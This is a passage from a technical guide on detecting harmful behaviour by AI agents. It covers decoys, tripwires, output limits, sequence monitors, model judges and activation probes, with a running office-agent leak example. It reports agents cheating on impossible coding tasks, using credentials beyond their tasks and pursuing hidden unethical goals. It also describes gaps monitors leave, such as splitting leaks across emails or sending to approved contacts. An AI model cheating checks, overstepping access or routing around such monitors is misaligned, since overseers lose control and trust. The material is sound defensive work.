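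Testers with neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful attacks. The average was 2.3 with decoys alone and 1.9 with both. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The warning didn't help testers avoid detection. Warned testers set off their first alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes.

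The perfect detection rate depended on the most sensitive alert, which went off when a single packet of data reached a decoy, so scanning the whole network was enough to trigger it. A stricter alert, for an attempt to log in to a decoy, caught only 33 of the 60. The network also had no ordinary users, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

Shade, Rogers and colleagues found in *The Moonraker Study* that deception on individual computers kept participants from completing a data theft. This is evidence that deception obstructs attackers, which is a different benefit from early warning.

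### Designing a tripwire

The team can design each tripwire in six steps.

1. **Choose the asset.** Take a harm from the hazard analysis and identify what the agent would have to use or touch to cause it, such as a payroll login or an outgoing attachment.
2. **Place the tripwire where the feared route passes.** A decoy that the agent has no reason to approach will never fire.
3. **Check that no legitimate route touches it.** Ask the people who run the system, then count matches in old runs. Paes de Barros recommended in 2003 that the staff who handle intrusion detection choose and place honeytokens, because they know the company's systems and procedures.
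4. **Fix the response in advance.** Write down what the software does at once, who examines the alert, and how normal service resumes.
5. **Fire it on purpose.** Confirm that the alert reaches a person and that the automatic response works.
6. **Review it on a set date.** A new task or tool can make the original claim about legitimate work false.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes an experiment in which the placement of decoys made a large difference. A small language model attacked a mock records service that had a real key exposed on a debugging page and several decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the model took the real key, exported the records within six requests and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the exposed key with a fake one. Another small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut the model off each time.

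In the same experiment, the model stole the records in all 20 sessions when the real key was exposed. Removing the key stopped every theft, whether or not a decoy took its place, so the decoy added no protection. A team should therefore remove the real weakness first and then consider leaving a decoy in its place as an alarm.

The office agent's leak takes only seconds, so software has to carry out the immediate response. The response should be easy to reverse, in case the alert is false. Ghifiardi's service blocked only the client that had used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. In a separate test, an alert from a decoy login led the service to refuse the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

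Tests of the alert should include variations on the expected event. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) checked bank transfers against a list of approved accounts but missed some because one model had added spaces to the account number.

### A decoy and a limit for the office agent

Suppose the team fears that the agent will find someone else's login and use it to read payroll data. The agent's scripts can search a shared folder of setup notes. The team removes any real passwords from the folder and adds a note containing a fake payroll login that doesn't give access to anything.

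The tripwire could fire when the agent opens the note or when it tries the login. The note is new, so the team has no record of either. But the team can count how often the agent opened five similar notes that no task required. Suppose it opened at least one of them in 120 of the 60,000 runs, mostly because an employee had asked it to search the whole folder for a phrase. An alert on opening the decoy would then produce about four false alarms a day, which would take up a fifth of the team's review capacity.

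Suppose also that no old run tried to log in with a password found in a file. By the rule of three, an alert on use of the fake login would raise at most one false alarm every ten days. The team should therefore log each time an agent opens the file, but raise an alert only when it tries the login. The response to an alert is to suspend the run, block the agent's code tool for 15 minutes and send the trajectory to a reviewer.

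A hard limit works better for the leak in the running example. The team can try several limits on its old runs. The counts here are invented.

| Limit | Old runs above it | Expected innocent triggers | Would fire on the leak of 140 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customer records read in one run | 2,400 | 80 a day | Yes |
| 500 customer records read in one run | 150 | 5 a day | No |
| 10 account numbers in attachments to an outside address | 3 | 1 every ten days | Yes |

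Counting records as the agent reads them gives earlier warning, but a limit low enough to detect the leak would produce four times as many alerts as the reviewers can handle. The limit on attachments is much more selective because it also takes the destination into account. The team should read the three old runs before treating them as innocent, since one could be an unnoticed leak. When a message triggers the attachment limit, the mail system holds it until a reviewer releases it, so a harmless message is only delayed.

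An agent could stay within this limit by sending the 140 records in 14 emails, so the team also needs a limit on the running total for each outside recipient. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) compared planted credentials with a limit on the estimated total leaked so far, using 50 artificial conversations in which an agent gradually leaked secrets. The planted credentials detected 6% of the leaks. The limit detected 90% with no false blocks, though it missed conversations that ended before the total reached the limit.

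### Decoys in an agent's environment

Few published experiments have put decoys in an AI agent's environment. Most are small, and most test whether a decoy exposes an attacker rather than an agent that misbehaves on its own.

Rassul and Rashid ran one of the larger experiments on tripwires. They gave agents three fake tools and five fake credentials as decoys, and checked the values in each tool call, such as recipients and account numbers, against an approved list. They then planted malicious instructions in the data that the agents read. Over 512 runs with each of four models, the approved list raised 458 alerts, far more than the 82 from the fake tools. The fake credentials raised none because the agents never browsed the files that contained them.

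The share of successful attacks that the system caught is uncertain. Rassul and Rashid report that it caught 117 of 129 against GPT-4o-mini, but elsewhere they say attacks on that model succeeded in 10% of 512 runs, or about 51. They also tried attacks written to avoid the traps, including some that told the agent a fake tool was a trap. Agents still called the fake tools 87 times across about 1,700 such runs.

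Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for planted credentials. If an agent can see m real credentials and k fake ones, and an attacker makes it leak one at random, then

chance of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a fake credential when it leaks. With one real credential, three fakes and a β of 1%, the chance is 74%. But the formula assumes that nothing distinguishes the fakes. *PHANTOM* (2026) argues that a skilled attacker can recognize credentials made from a template, because real ones contain details of the organization that uses them. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests on single requests, planted credentials exposed only 30% of attacks, although they raised no false alarms on harmless requests. The detector read the agent's text but not its tool calls, through which the office agent's leaks would pass.

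A whole task can also serve as a decoy. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests, which means any pass reveals cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often. The office team could occasionally ask its agent to summarize a complaints file that doesn't exist. A confident summary would suggest that the agent invents results.

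Even that would need checking, because the agent might have found a real file with a similar name. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends treating a pass on an impossible item as an alarm rather than automatic proof of cheating, since a coincidence, an ambiguous item or a scoring bug can produce the same result.

### Innocent triggers

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims that a call to a fake tool, such as one named "admin_shell", reveals a planted instruction with 100% precision, because no harmless request leads to such a call. However, the detector it describes can also fire when the input text only mentions the fake tool's name, so a technician's ticket about an "admin_shell" would be enough to trigger it.

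A legitimate agent may use a decoy if it looks helpful for the task, as happened in one of Ghifiardi's experiments. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the fake key there instead and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. Two runs are too few to establish a rate.

Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 harmless runs. Their 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 0.79%, which would still allow about 16 false alerts a day in the office. The true bound is probably higher, because the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each. They gave their fake tools names like "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server" so that a normal agent would never use them by accident. A fake payroll login is more believable, so it is more likely to tempt an honest agent.

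Agents also go beyond what their tasks require. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 15 combinations of agent software and model on 500 harmless coding tasks. Depending on the combination, between 0.2% and 27.7% of runs crossed a boundary that the researchers had set in advance, for example by reading credentials or deleting the only copy of them. Sonnet 4.6 crossed a boundary in 1.1% of runs with one agent product and 27.7% with another. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers built temptations into the tasks. The difference between products is still a reason to recount how often agents set off tripwires innocently whenever the software around the model changes.

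Whether such an alert is false depends on the tripwire's purpose. The office team wants to know about harm from any cause, so the alert is real if an agent tries the payroll login out of excessive helpfulness, because using a login nobody gave it is wrong. The same alert would be false if the team wanted to detect only attackers. Reviewers should record cases of excessive helpfulness separately from innocent ones, such as a script that opens every file in a folder.

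### Routes without a tripwire

A tripwire that hasn't fired is evidence only about the route it covers. In the running example, the fake payroll login stays untouched during the leak, and the list of allowed recipients raises no alert because the employee named the contractor. Without the limit on attachments, 140 customers' details would leak even though both tripwires were working. Rassul and Rashid's system has the same gap, because an agent that emails stolen data to an approved contact passes every check.

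Harm that the tripwires miss also raises the upper bound on the harm rate. If the tripwires would catch 30% of harmful runs and the team has no other way to notice them, the bound after 60,000 quiet runs is 1 in 6,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. The 30% would be a guess until the team tests the tripwires on staged misbehavior, and it would be too high if the agent recognizes decoys as tests and avoids them.

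Tripwires help only with harms someone has imagined, so a broad anomaly monitor is still useful for catching surprises such as the false police tip.

### Before the harm or at the moment of harm

Some tripwires fire while the harm is still several steps away, and others fire on the harmful action itself.

| Event | Timing | Situation when the alert fires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its own permissions | Before harm | It has wider access but may not have used it |
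| The agent tries the fake payroll login | Before harm | It has reached no payroll data |
| The agent reads more than 500 customer records | Before harm | The data are still inside the company |
| The agent retries too often after a refusal | Before harm, if the retries failed | It hasn't reached what it was refused |
| The agent emails a recipient outside the allowed list | At the moment of harm | The message is leaving |
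| The agent attaches more than ten account numbers to an outside email | At the moment of harm | The data are leaving |
| The agent exceeds its spending limit | At the moment of harm | Earlier payments have already gone through |

A tripwire on the harmful action itself can still prevent the harm if software checks the tool call before running it. Rassul and Rashid's checks work this way and add less than 50 milliseconds to each call. If the team instead applies the same rule by searching the mail log every hour, the result is a lagging indicator.

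Tripwires that fire earlier usually produce more false alarms, because more legitimate work resembles the early steps of a harmful run. Opening the decoy note is an earlier sign than trying the login, but in the worked example it would require four reviews a day instead of at most one every ten days. The team can use early events to trigger low-effort automatic responses, such as holding the run's outgoing email for inspection, and reserve its reviewers for later events that are harder to explain as legitimate work.

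## Warnings from the sequence of actions

A tripwire fires only on a single event that someone has specified in advance. The office agent's leak consists of ordinary events, so a monitor might do better by using the whole run so far to estimate how likely a harmful tool action is in the remaining steps. Several recent systems do this, and their published detection rates are high. But part of that success seems to come from identifying the type of task the agent has, which a team can find out before launch.

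### Three facts and five risk levels

SafetyDrift, which Dhodapkar and Pishori published in March 2026, reduces everything an agent has done so far to three facts:

- **Data exposure** is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed: none, public, internal, sensitive, or credentials such as passwords.
- **Tool power** is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code, or using the network.
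- **Reversibility** is whether someone could undo what it has done: fully, partly or not at all.

Data exposure and tool power never fall during a run. An agent that has read a password has still read it ten steps later, so the current state reflects some of what happened in earlier steps.

The three facts have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, tried in order until one fits, assign each combination to one of five risk levels (SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL or VIOLATED). For example, reading sensitive data is MILD, and running code after reading it is ELEVATED. Reading credentials and running code is CRITICAL. An irreversible network action after reading sensitive data or credentials is VIOLATED.

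Under these rules, the office agent's leak would look like this:

| Step | Data exposure | Tool power | Reversible? | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search complaints | Sensitive | Reading | Yes | MILD |
| 2. Run script | Sensitive | Running code | Yes | ELEVATED |
| 3. Write working file | Sensitive | Running code | Yes | ELEVATED |
| 4. Email contractor | Sensitive | Network | No | VIOLATED |

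An alert at MILD would come three steps before the email.

### The chance of a violation within five steps

SafetyDrift treats the risk levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. VIOLATED is an absorbing level, one that a run never leaves, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities by counting 2,375 steps in 285 runs. Each row below gives the chance of moving from one level to another in a single step.

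| From | SAFE | MILD | ELEVATED | CRITICAL | VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| MILD | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| ELEVATED | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| CRITICAL | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| VIOLATED | – | – | – | – | 100% |

Applying the table five times to 100 hypothetical runs at MILD gives the chance of a violation within five steps. After one step, 74 are still at MILD, 13 are at ELEVATED and 13 are at VIOLATED. On the second step, 13% of the 74 and 7% of the 13 at ELEVATED also reach VIOLATED, which brings the total to 13 + 9.6 + 0.9 = 23.5.

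| Steps taken | MILD | ELEVATED | CRITICAL | VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 54.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 6.4 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 8.9 | 45.4 |

This is the MILD–VIOLATED entry of P⁵, where P is the transition table. The paper's figure is 46.3%, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding in the table.

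The paper also reports that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from the chain's design. It has no level for a finished task, so a run can only stay where it is or get worse. According to the table, a run at MILD would take an average of about 11 more steps to reach VIOLATED, but the average run lasted only 8.3 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps as the relevant figure.

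The chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3% from MILD but only 29.5% from CRITICAL, a supposedly worse level, because the table mixes different kinds of task. Runs at MILD came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, every one of which ended in a violation, while runs at CRITICAL came from all kinds. With a separate table for each category, the five-step chance from MILD was 85.1% for research and communication tasks. For system administration and code debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

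### A high score on 72 test runs

The experiment had 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories: research and communication, data handling, system administration, and code debugging. An agent based on Claude Sonnet performed them over 357 runs in a simulated environment.

The monitor receives the task's category. After each proposed action, it updates the three facts, uses that category's table to look up the chance of a violation, and raises an alert if the chance exceeds a threshold. The lookup takes less than a microsecond.

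Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 runs they had held back, 38 with violations and 34 without. They compared it with a keyword monitor, which flagged any use of a network tool and any code run on sensitive data. They also used a smaller model, Claude Haiku, to judge each action, either alone or with the three most recent actions for context.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False positive rate |
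|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Model judge, one action | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Model judge, recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's alerts came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. The keyword monitor did badly partly because it could only react when the agent used a dangerous tool, which was often too late to count as a warning. Showing the judge more of each run made it more likely to flag any run, so it caught two more violations but also flagged three more harmless runs.

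### Task type does almost as well

These results call for caution because the rules that define a violation use the same three facts as the monitor, and nobody checked independently whether each run had leaked anything. SafetyDrift records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. If the office agent had sent the contractor only the clean one-page summary, the rules would still have labeled the run VIOLATED. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks.

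It also affects the comparison with the model judge. If the judge was given a harmless summary and approved the email, the approval would count as a miss even though it may have been correct.

The labels divide almost completely by task category:

| Category | Runs | Labeled violations | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
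| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| Total | 357 | 186 | 171 |

Flagging every research, communication and data-handling task before it began, regardless of the agent's behavior, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise 20 false alarms in 171 harmless runs (11.7%). SafetyDrift caught 94.7% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%.

The match may be even closer on the 72 test runs, which Dhodapkar and Pishori drew so that each category and outcome was represented in proportion. An exactly proportional draw would include 36 violations and four harmless runs from the two flagged categories. Flagging those categories would then catch 36 of 38 violations with four false alarms in 34 harmless runs, matching the monitor's score exactly. A more elaborate version of the chain, which also used the previous risk level, got the same score.

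SafetyDrift may still have learned something beyond the task category, since two monitors can have the same totals and flag different runs. Testing this requires comparing runs within a category. Every research and communication run was a violation, so those categories can't provide the test, and the two technical categories had only six violations between them. Data handling had roughly 16 violations and four harmless runs in the test set, too few to settle the question. The paper doesn't report detection by category.

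Other results in the paper also suggest that the task matters more than the details of the agent's behavior. When Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 19 tasks with Claude Haiku instead of Sonnet, all the communication runs were again violations and none of the technical ones were. The researchers suggest that task structure and access to tools may cause the pattern, though 19 runs are too few to establish this.

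This helps a team with no incidents, because the team can list its tasks and the tools each one needs before the agent runs. Suppose that 1,200 of the office agent's 2,000 daily runs read customer records, 200 send email outside the company, and 60 do both. Only those 60 can leak customer records by email within a single run. SafetyDrift's rules would label all 60 a day as violations, or 1,800 in the first month, so the label is better understood as a measure of *opportunity* for harm.

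Sixty runs are still three times as many as the reviewers can examine, so the category shouldn't trigger an alert, but the team can use it to decide what the agent is allowed to do. A run that summarizes complaints doesn't need account numbers, so the search tool could remove them. Tasks that never involve outsiders could run without access to outside email. For the runs that need both, the mail system can inspect every attachment. A sequence monitor is then useful only if it can separate harmful from harmless runs among those 60, which is much harder than telling the 60 apart from code-debugging runs.

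### A chain for each task

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, learns a separate chain for each task. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot that might leave a stove unattended, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than permitted. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.

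The system then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. A model checker is a program that calculates whether a system will satisfy a formal rule and how likely that is. Here, it calculates the chance that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

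Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, learning each chain from 30 runs.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent if its chance of staying safe is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the run if the chance is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run if the chance is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

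At the same threshold, warning the agent preserved far more useful work than stopping it, but allowed more unsafe runs. The strictest monitor reduced unsafe runs mostly by preventing the agent from finishing anything.

Learning a chain for each task avoids SafetyDrift's problem of mixed categories, but it requires examples of the unsafe state. These were plentiful in a test where two runs in five were unsafe. The office team's records contain no known leak, so the observed probability of moving to "leaked" would be zero from every state. Wang and colleagues handle unseen moves with the add-one remedy described earlier, but only for moves the expert considers possible. The office's estimate of leak risk would therefore come entirely from the added counts.

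As with the forecasts of rare behavior described earlier, the team could instead predict a more common event, such as the agent writing a file of account numbers. The agent writes about 40 such files a day, so the team would have about 1,200 examples after the first month. The team would still have to reason out how such a file could lead to a leak.

Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to formally guarantee the accuracy of their estimate; they used 30. The office has enough runs in total, but perhaps not enough for each kind of task.

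### Learning from final outcomes

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard need people to choose which facts matter, but the September 2026 version of PrefixGuard learns them from completed runs whose only label is final success or failure. Huang and colleagues convert each step into a record of the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. A small neural network reads these records in order, keeps a running summary, and updates the estimated risk after each step.

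The warning horizon determines how to convert a run's final label into a target for each prefix. With a horizon of three steps, a prefix counts as risky if the run fails and no more than three steps remain. In a failed run of 20 steps, the prefixes ending at steps 17 to 20 are risky, and the earlier ones are not, even if the agent made the mistake that caused the failure at step 5. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 prefixes are risky.

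The data came from four public collections containing about 62,000 agent runs in total: WebArena (websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied skilled tasks) and TerminalBench (work in a command line). At the target false alarm rate of 10% described earlier, and averaged over the horizons, the share of failed runs that the monitor caught was lowest on WebArena, at 56.1%, and highest on τ²-Bench, at 93.0%. On τ²-Bench, however, the monitor exceeded the target, flagging between 10.8% and 13.1% of successful runs, depending on the horizon.

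For a team without incidents, the methods that PrefixGuard outperformed are at least as informative as PrefixGuard itself. Three of them came from anomaly detection in software logs and learned only from successful runs, much as the office team would build a baseline from its clean record.

- DeepLog predicts each event from the events before it, and raises its score when the actual events are surprising. It caught between 18% and 56% of failed runs.
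- LogBERT hides some events and tries to fill them in from the rest. It caught between 8% and 15%, though it flagged 6% to 10% of successful runs, so it was hardly better than random alerts.
- PCA, a much simpler statistical method, looks for unusual combinations of event counts. It caught every failed run on three of the four collections, but with only 4% to 8% of the run remaining on average.

This comparison is weaker evidence against anomaly detection than it appears, because PrefixGuard had the full text of each step, while PCA worked from event counts and another older method had only the tool's name and status. PrefixGuard's advantage therefore comes partly from richer data and partly from training on failures.

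The order of the steps may matter little. Huang and colleagues also trained a network that averaged the text features of all the steps so far, ignoring their order. It ranked risky prefixes at least as well as PrefixGuard in 15 of 24 combinations of collection and horizon. Order helped most when the horizon was short. For a first monitor, a count of what the agent has touched may be nearly as good as a model of the sequence.

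As with SafetyDrift, part of the score could come from knowledge of the task. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, nearly 400 per task, so a network could learn which tasks usually fail and raise its estimate as soon as it recognized one. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

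The office team has no labeled leaks to train PrefixGuard on. Labels for task failure, such as records of which summaries employees rejected, would be a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues found rule-breaking more often in failed runs (19 of 94, or 20%) than in the successful runs mentioned earlier (21 of 265, or 8%), but a monitor that predicted task failure perfectly would still have missed 21 of the 40 rule-breaking runs.

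### Lead time against detection

A monitor that warns earlier has less evidence to go on, so it usually raises more false alarms or misses more harm. Wang and colleagues' tests on a driving simulator show the increase in false alarms. The figures below are for one collision scenario.

| Alert if the chance of staying safe is below | Warning before the collision | Safe scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
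| 30% | 12.6 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 23.0 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 38.7 seconds | 100% |

The monitor gave 38.7 seconds of warning at a threshold where it also flagged every safe scenario, so the warning did not distinguish unsafe scenarios from safe ones. At the threshold with no false alarms, the longest warning in any scenario was 15.8 seconds, and the warning in another collision scenario was a third of a second.

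PrefixGuard's results at different horizons show the tradeoff in missed failures. Each cell in the table gives the share of failed runs caught, then the average lead time as a share of the run.

| Collection | Three-step horizon | Longest limited horizon | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51%, 4% | 55%, 10% | 66%, 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7%, 17% | 86%, 38% | 88%, 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74%, 6% | 55%, 33% | 70%, 56% |
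| TerminalBench | 96%, 22% | 81%, 48% | 88%, 62% |

On three of the collections, lead time roughly doubled or better when the horizon went from three steps to the longest limited setting, but detection fell by 14 to 19 points. On WebArena, detection rose with the horizon. The unlimited horizon seems to offer the best overall trade-off between lead time and detection, but recognizing a difficult task would also help most at that setting.

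Published lead times are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues count a missed failure as a lead time of zero, while SafetyDrift's average of 3.7 steps covers only the violations it detected. If a monitor catches half of all leaks, four steps ahead each time, its average lead time is four steps by SafetyDrift's method and two by Huang and colleagues' method.

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to write a short forecast of how a run will continue and then judge whether the run is safe. When the guard was given only the first quarter of a run, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 17.5% with half the run, 12.1% with three-quarters and 7.2% with all of it. Forecasting helped on a benchmark of long computer tasks, where attacks succeeded 21.1% of the time against a version trained without forecasts and 7.5% against the full system. The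 guard's training data were 75,180 examples from simulated runs, labeled by another model, so the approach needs no real incidents, though someone has to think of the risks to simulate.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could predict if an agent's current action, or a specific later one, would break a safety rule. Several models missed many more violations when predicting later actions, even though their accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can hide these misses because most actions are safe. If five actions in 100 break a rule, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects no violations.

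Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the safety gains came from the content of the predictions. In one setup, a guard blocked any action that it predicted would be unsafe, which raised the agent's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When they reversed the predictions, so that the guard blocked actions it predicted would be safe and allowed the rest, the safety score rose further, to 90.1. But the agent's task completion score fell to 13.7, from 82.4 with the normal predictions, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule. A team that sees fewer incidents after installing a monitor should therefore check whether interrupting runs at random would have produced the same drop.

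A warning can also come too early, before the evidence justifies it. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 simulated runs, each marked at two points: the first visible sign of danger and the step at which the harm would become irreversible. It tests whether 16 language models, following each run, can stop it between those points. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped at the right time and named the right kind of risk in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs before any sign of danger had appeared and only 0.4% too late.

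Words such as "transfer" and "knife" seemed to cause some of the early stops. When Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 732 early stops shifted into the correct period, but only 27 of 700 did for the smaller QwQ-32B. So most early stops had some other cause. The test is also easier than monitoring a real office, because every run was heading for harm and the designers had written a warning sign into each one. Most real runs involve no harm, and a real leak may show no visible sign before the email is sent.

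The office team can choose a horizon based on how it would respond to a warning. Since the mail system can hold a message until someone releases it, one step of lead time is enough to prevent a leak by email. The team should therefore wait until the agent has written the working file, or even composed the email, because the monitor can then inspect the actual contents and detect leaks more accurately. If the code tool can't pause or undo a script that deletes customer records, the team needs an earlier warning and has to accept more false alarms, unless it adds a pause to the tool.

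## Warnings from model judges, written reasoning and internal activations

Monitors can also look for signs of what an agent is about to do, whereas those described so far work from its past actions. A second AI model can read the run so far and judge whether it is heading toward misbehavior. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may mention the harmful action. The agent's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may also change before a harmful tool call.

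An agent can cause harm without intending to, as when the office agent carelessly attaches the working file. A monitor would then have no intention to detect. It could still predict the leak from the account numbers in the file, but recognizing a dangerous situation is a different task from recognizing a plan to cause harm.

### Judging a run before its first wrong step

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict harm from steps that each look innocent. It contains 1,000 paired trajectories of five to ten steps from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Both trajectories in a pair involve the same task, but one has a hidden goal that leads to an unethical act. The monitor is given only the steps before the first overtly wrong one. In one example, a university publishes its admission criteria, adjusts the weights in its scoring rubric and discusses how well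 applicants fit with faculty members. Each step is ordinary, but together they lead up to choosing candidates with ties to particular professors.

The benchmark's measure is Prefix Foresight F1, or PFF(p), the F1 score of a monitor that sees the first p% of those earlier steps:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The scores below are averages over the five domains.

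| Monitor | First 40% of the steps | All steps before the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.816 | 0.852 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.258 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.266 | 0.796 |
| Linear probe | 0.044 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.613 |
| Three safety classifiers | 0.040 to 0.150 | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The human score comes from a sample of the trajectories and excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. The safety classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The largest one did well once the overtly wrong steps were visible, so it could recognize harm but was weak at foreseeing it.

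Most monitors had little evidence early in a run. When six steps precede the wrong one, the first 40% is only two steps, and Gemma3-27B's score at the 40% mark was less than a third of its final score. But GPT-4o scored better with fewer steps. A forecast shouldn't improve with less evidence, so GPT-4o's score may depend partly on the wording of the trajectories or on some inconsistency in the test.

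The Qwen3 versions that reason before answering scored lower than the versions that answer directly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score fell from 0.796 to 0.588. In most of the harmful runs that the reasoning versions missed, they either took a formal procedure as a sign of good faith or judged each step alone and overlooked the pattern.

### When harm is rare

Half of the trajectories are harmful, so a monitor that always answered "unethical" would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives a score of 0.667. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.667 in every domain, and GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.613.

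For an agent that rarely does harm, though, a monitor that scores below 0.667 can be better than one that scores above it. A monitor that caught 40% of harmful runs and never raised a false alarm would score only 0.571, but the office team would much prefer it to one that flagged all 2,000 runs a day.

*PreAct-Bench* also estimates precision when 8% of cases are harmful, a rate taken from studies of malicious user requests. Gemma3-27B would miss 14% of harmful runs, and 35% of its alerts would be real. These figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 14%, or 280 false alerts a day in the office. GPT-5.4 would miss 31% of harmful runs but raised no false alarms in the test. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be 0.3% or more, or at least six false alerts a day. Gemma3-27B has the higher F1 score, but GPT-5.4 is the better choice for a team that can do 20 reviews a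 day.

Reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's detection rate from 68% to 56%, but by the same calculation it is still worth using, because it also cut the false positive rate from roughly 7% to 1%, just within the office's review capacity. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning lowered the detection rate from 73% to 48% and barely changed precision.

GPT-5-mini wrote all the trajectories, which may explain why it scored highest, so the benchmark leaves it out of the ranking. An editing step removed telltale phrases such as "frame as" from the harmful versions, but monitors still did worse on runs whose individual steps looked more innocent. The monitors seem to rely partly on suspicious wording, which a real agent's logs may not contain. SafetyDrift's model judges, which worked from an agent's actions, missed many violations.

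### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained to separate two kinds of run. At each layer of the model, each word or piece of a word has its own list of activations, h₁ to h_d, where d is usually in the thousands. The probe gives each activation a weight w and adds a constant b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

Suppose a model had only three activations, with values 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0, with b = −0.5. The score would be 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts this to a 73% probability that the run is harmful.

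Researchers fit the probe's weights to recorded activations from many labeled runs, choosing the weights that best separate harmful runs from harmless ones. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the harmless runs from those of the harmful runs and use the difference as the weights. Both methods require examples of harmful and harmless runs.

A probe can use the agent's own activations or those of a second model that reads the agent's trajectory. The *PreAct-Bench* probe took the second approach, using activations from the open model Llama 3.3 70B as it processed trajectories that GPT-5-mini had written. A company that rents its agent from a developer could do the same on its own computers.

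### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) also put probes on a second model, but they scored complete trajectories. They used six collections of labeled agent runs and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. When half of the runs are unsafe, flagging every run scores only 33 out of 100.

The best open safety classifier averaged 62.3. A linear probe on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 80.7, and a version that combined activations from several layers reached 86.2.

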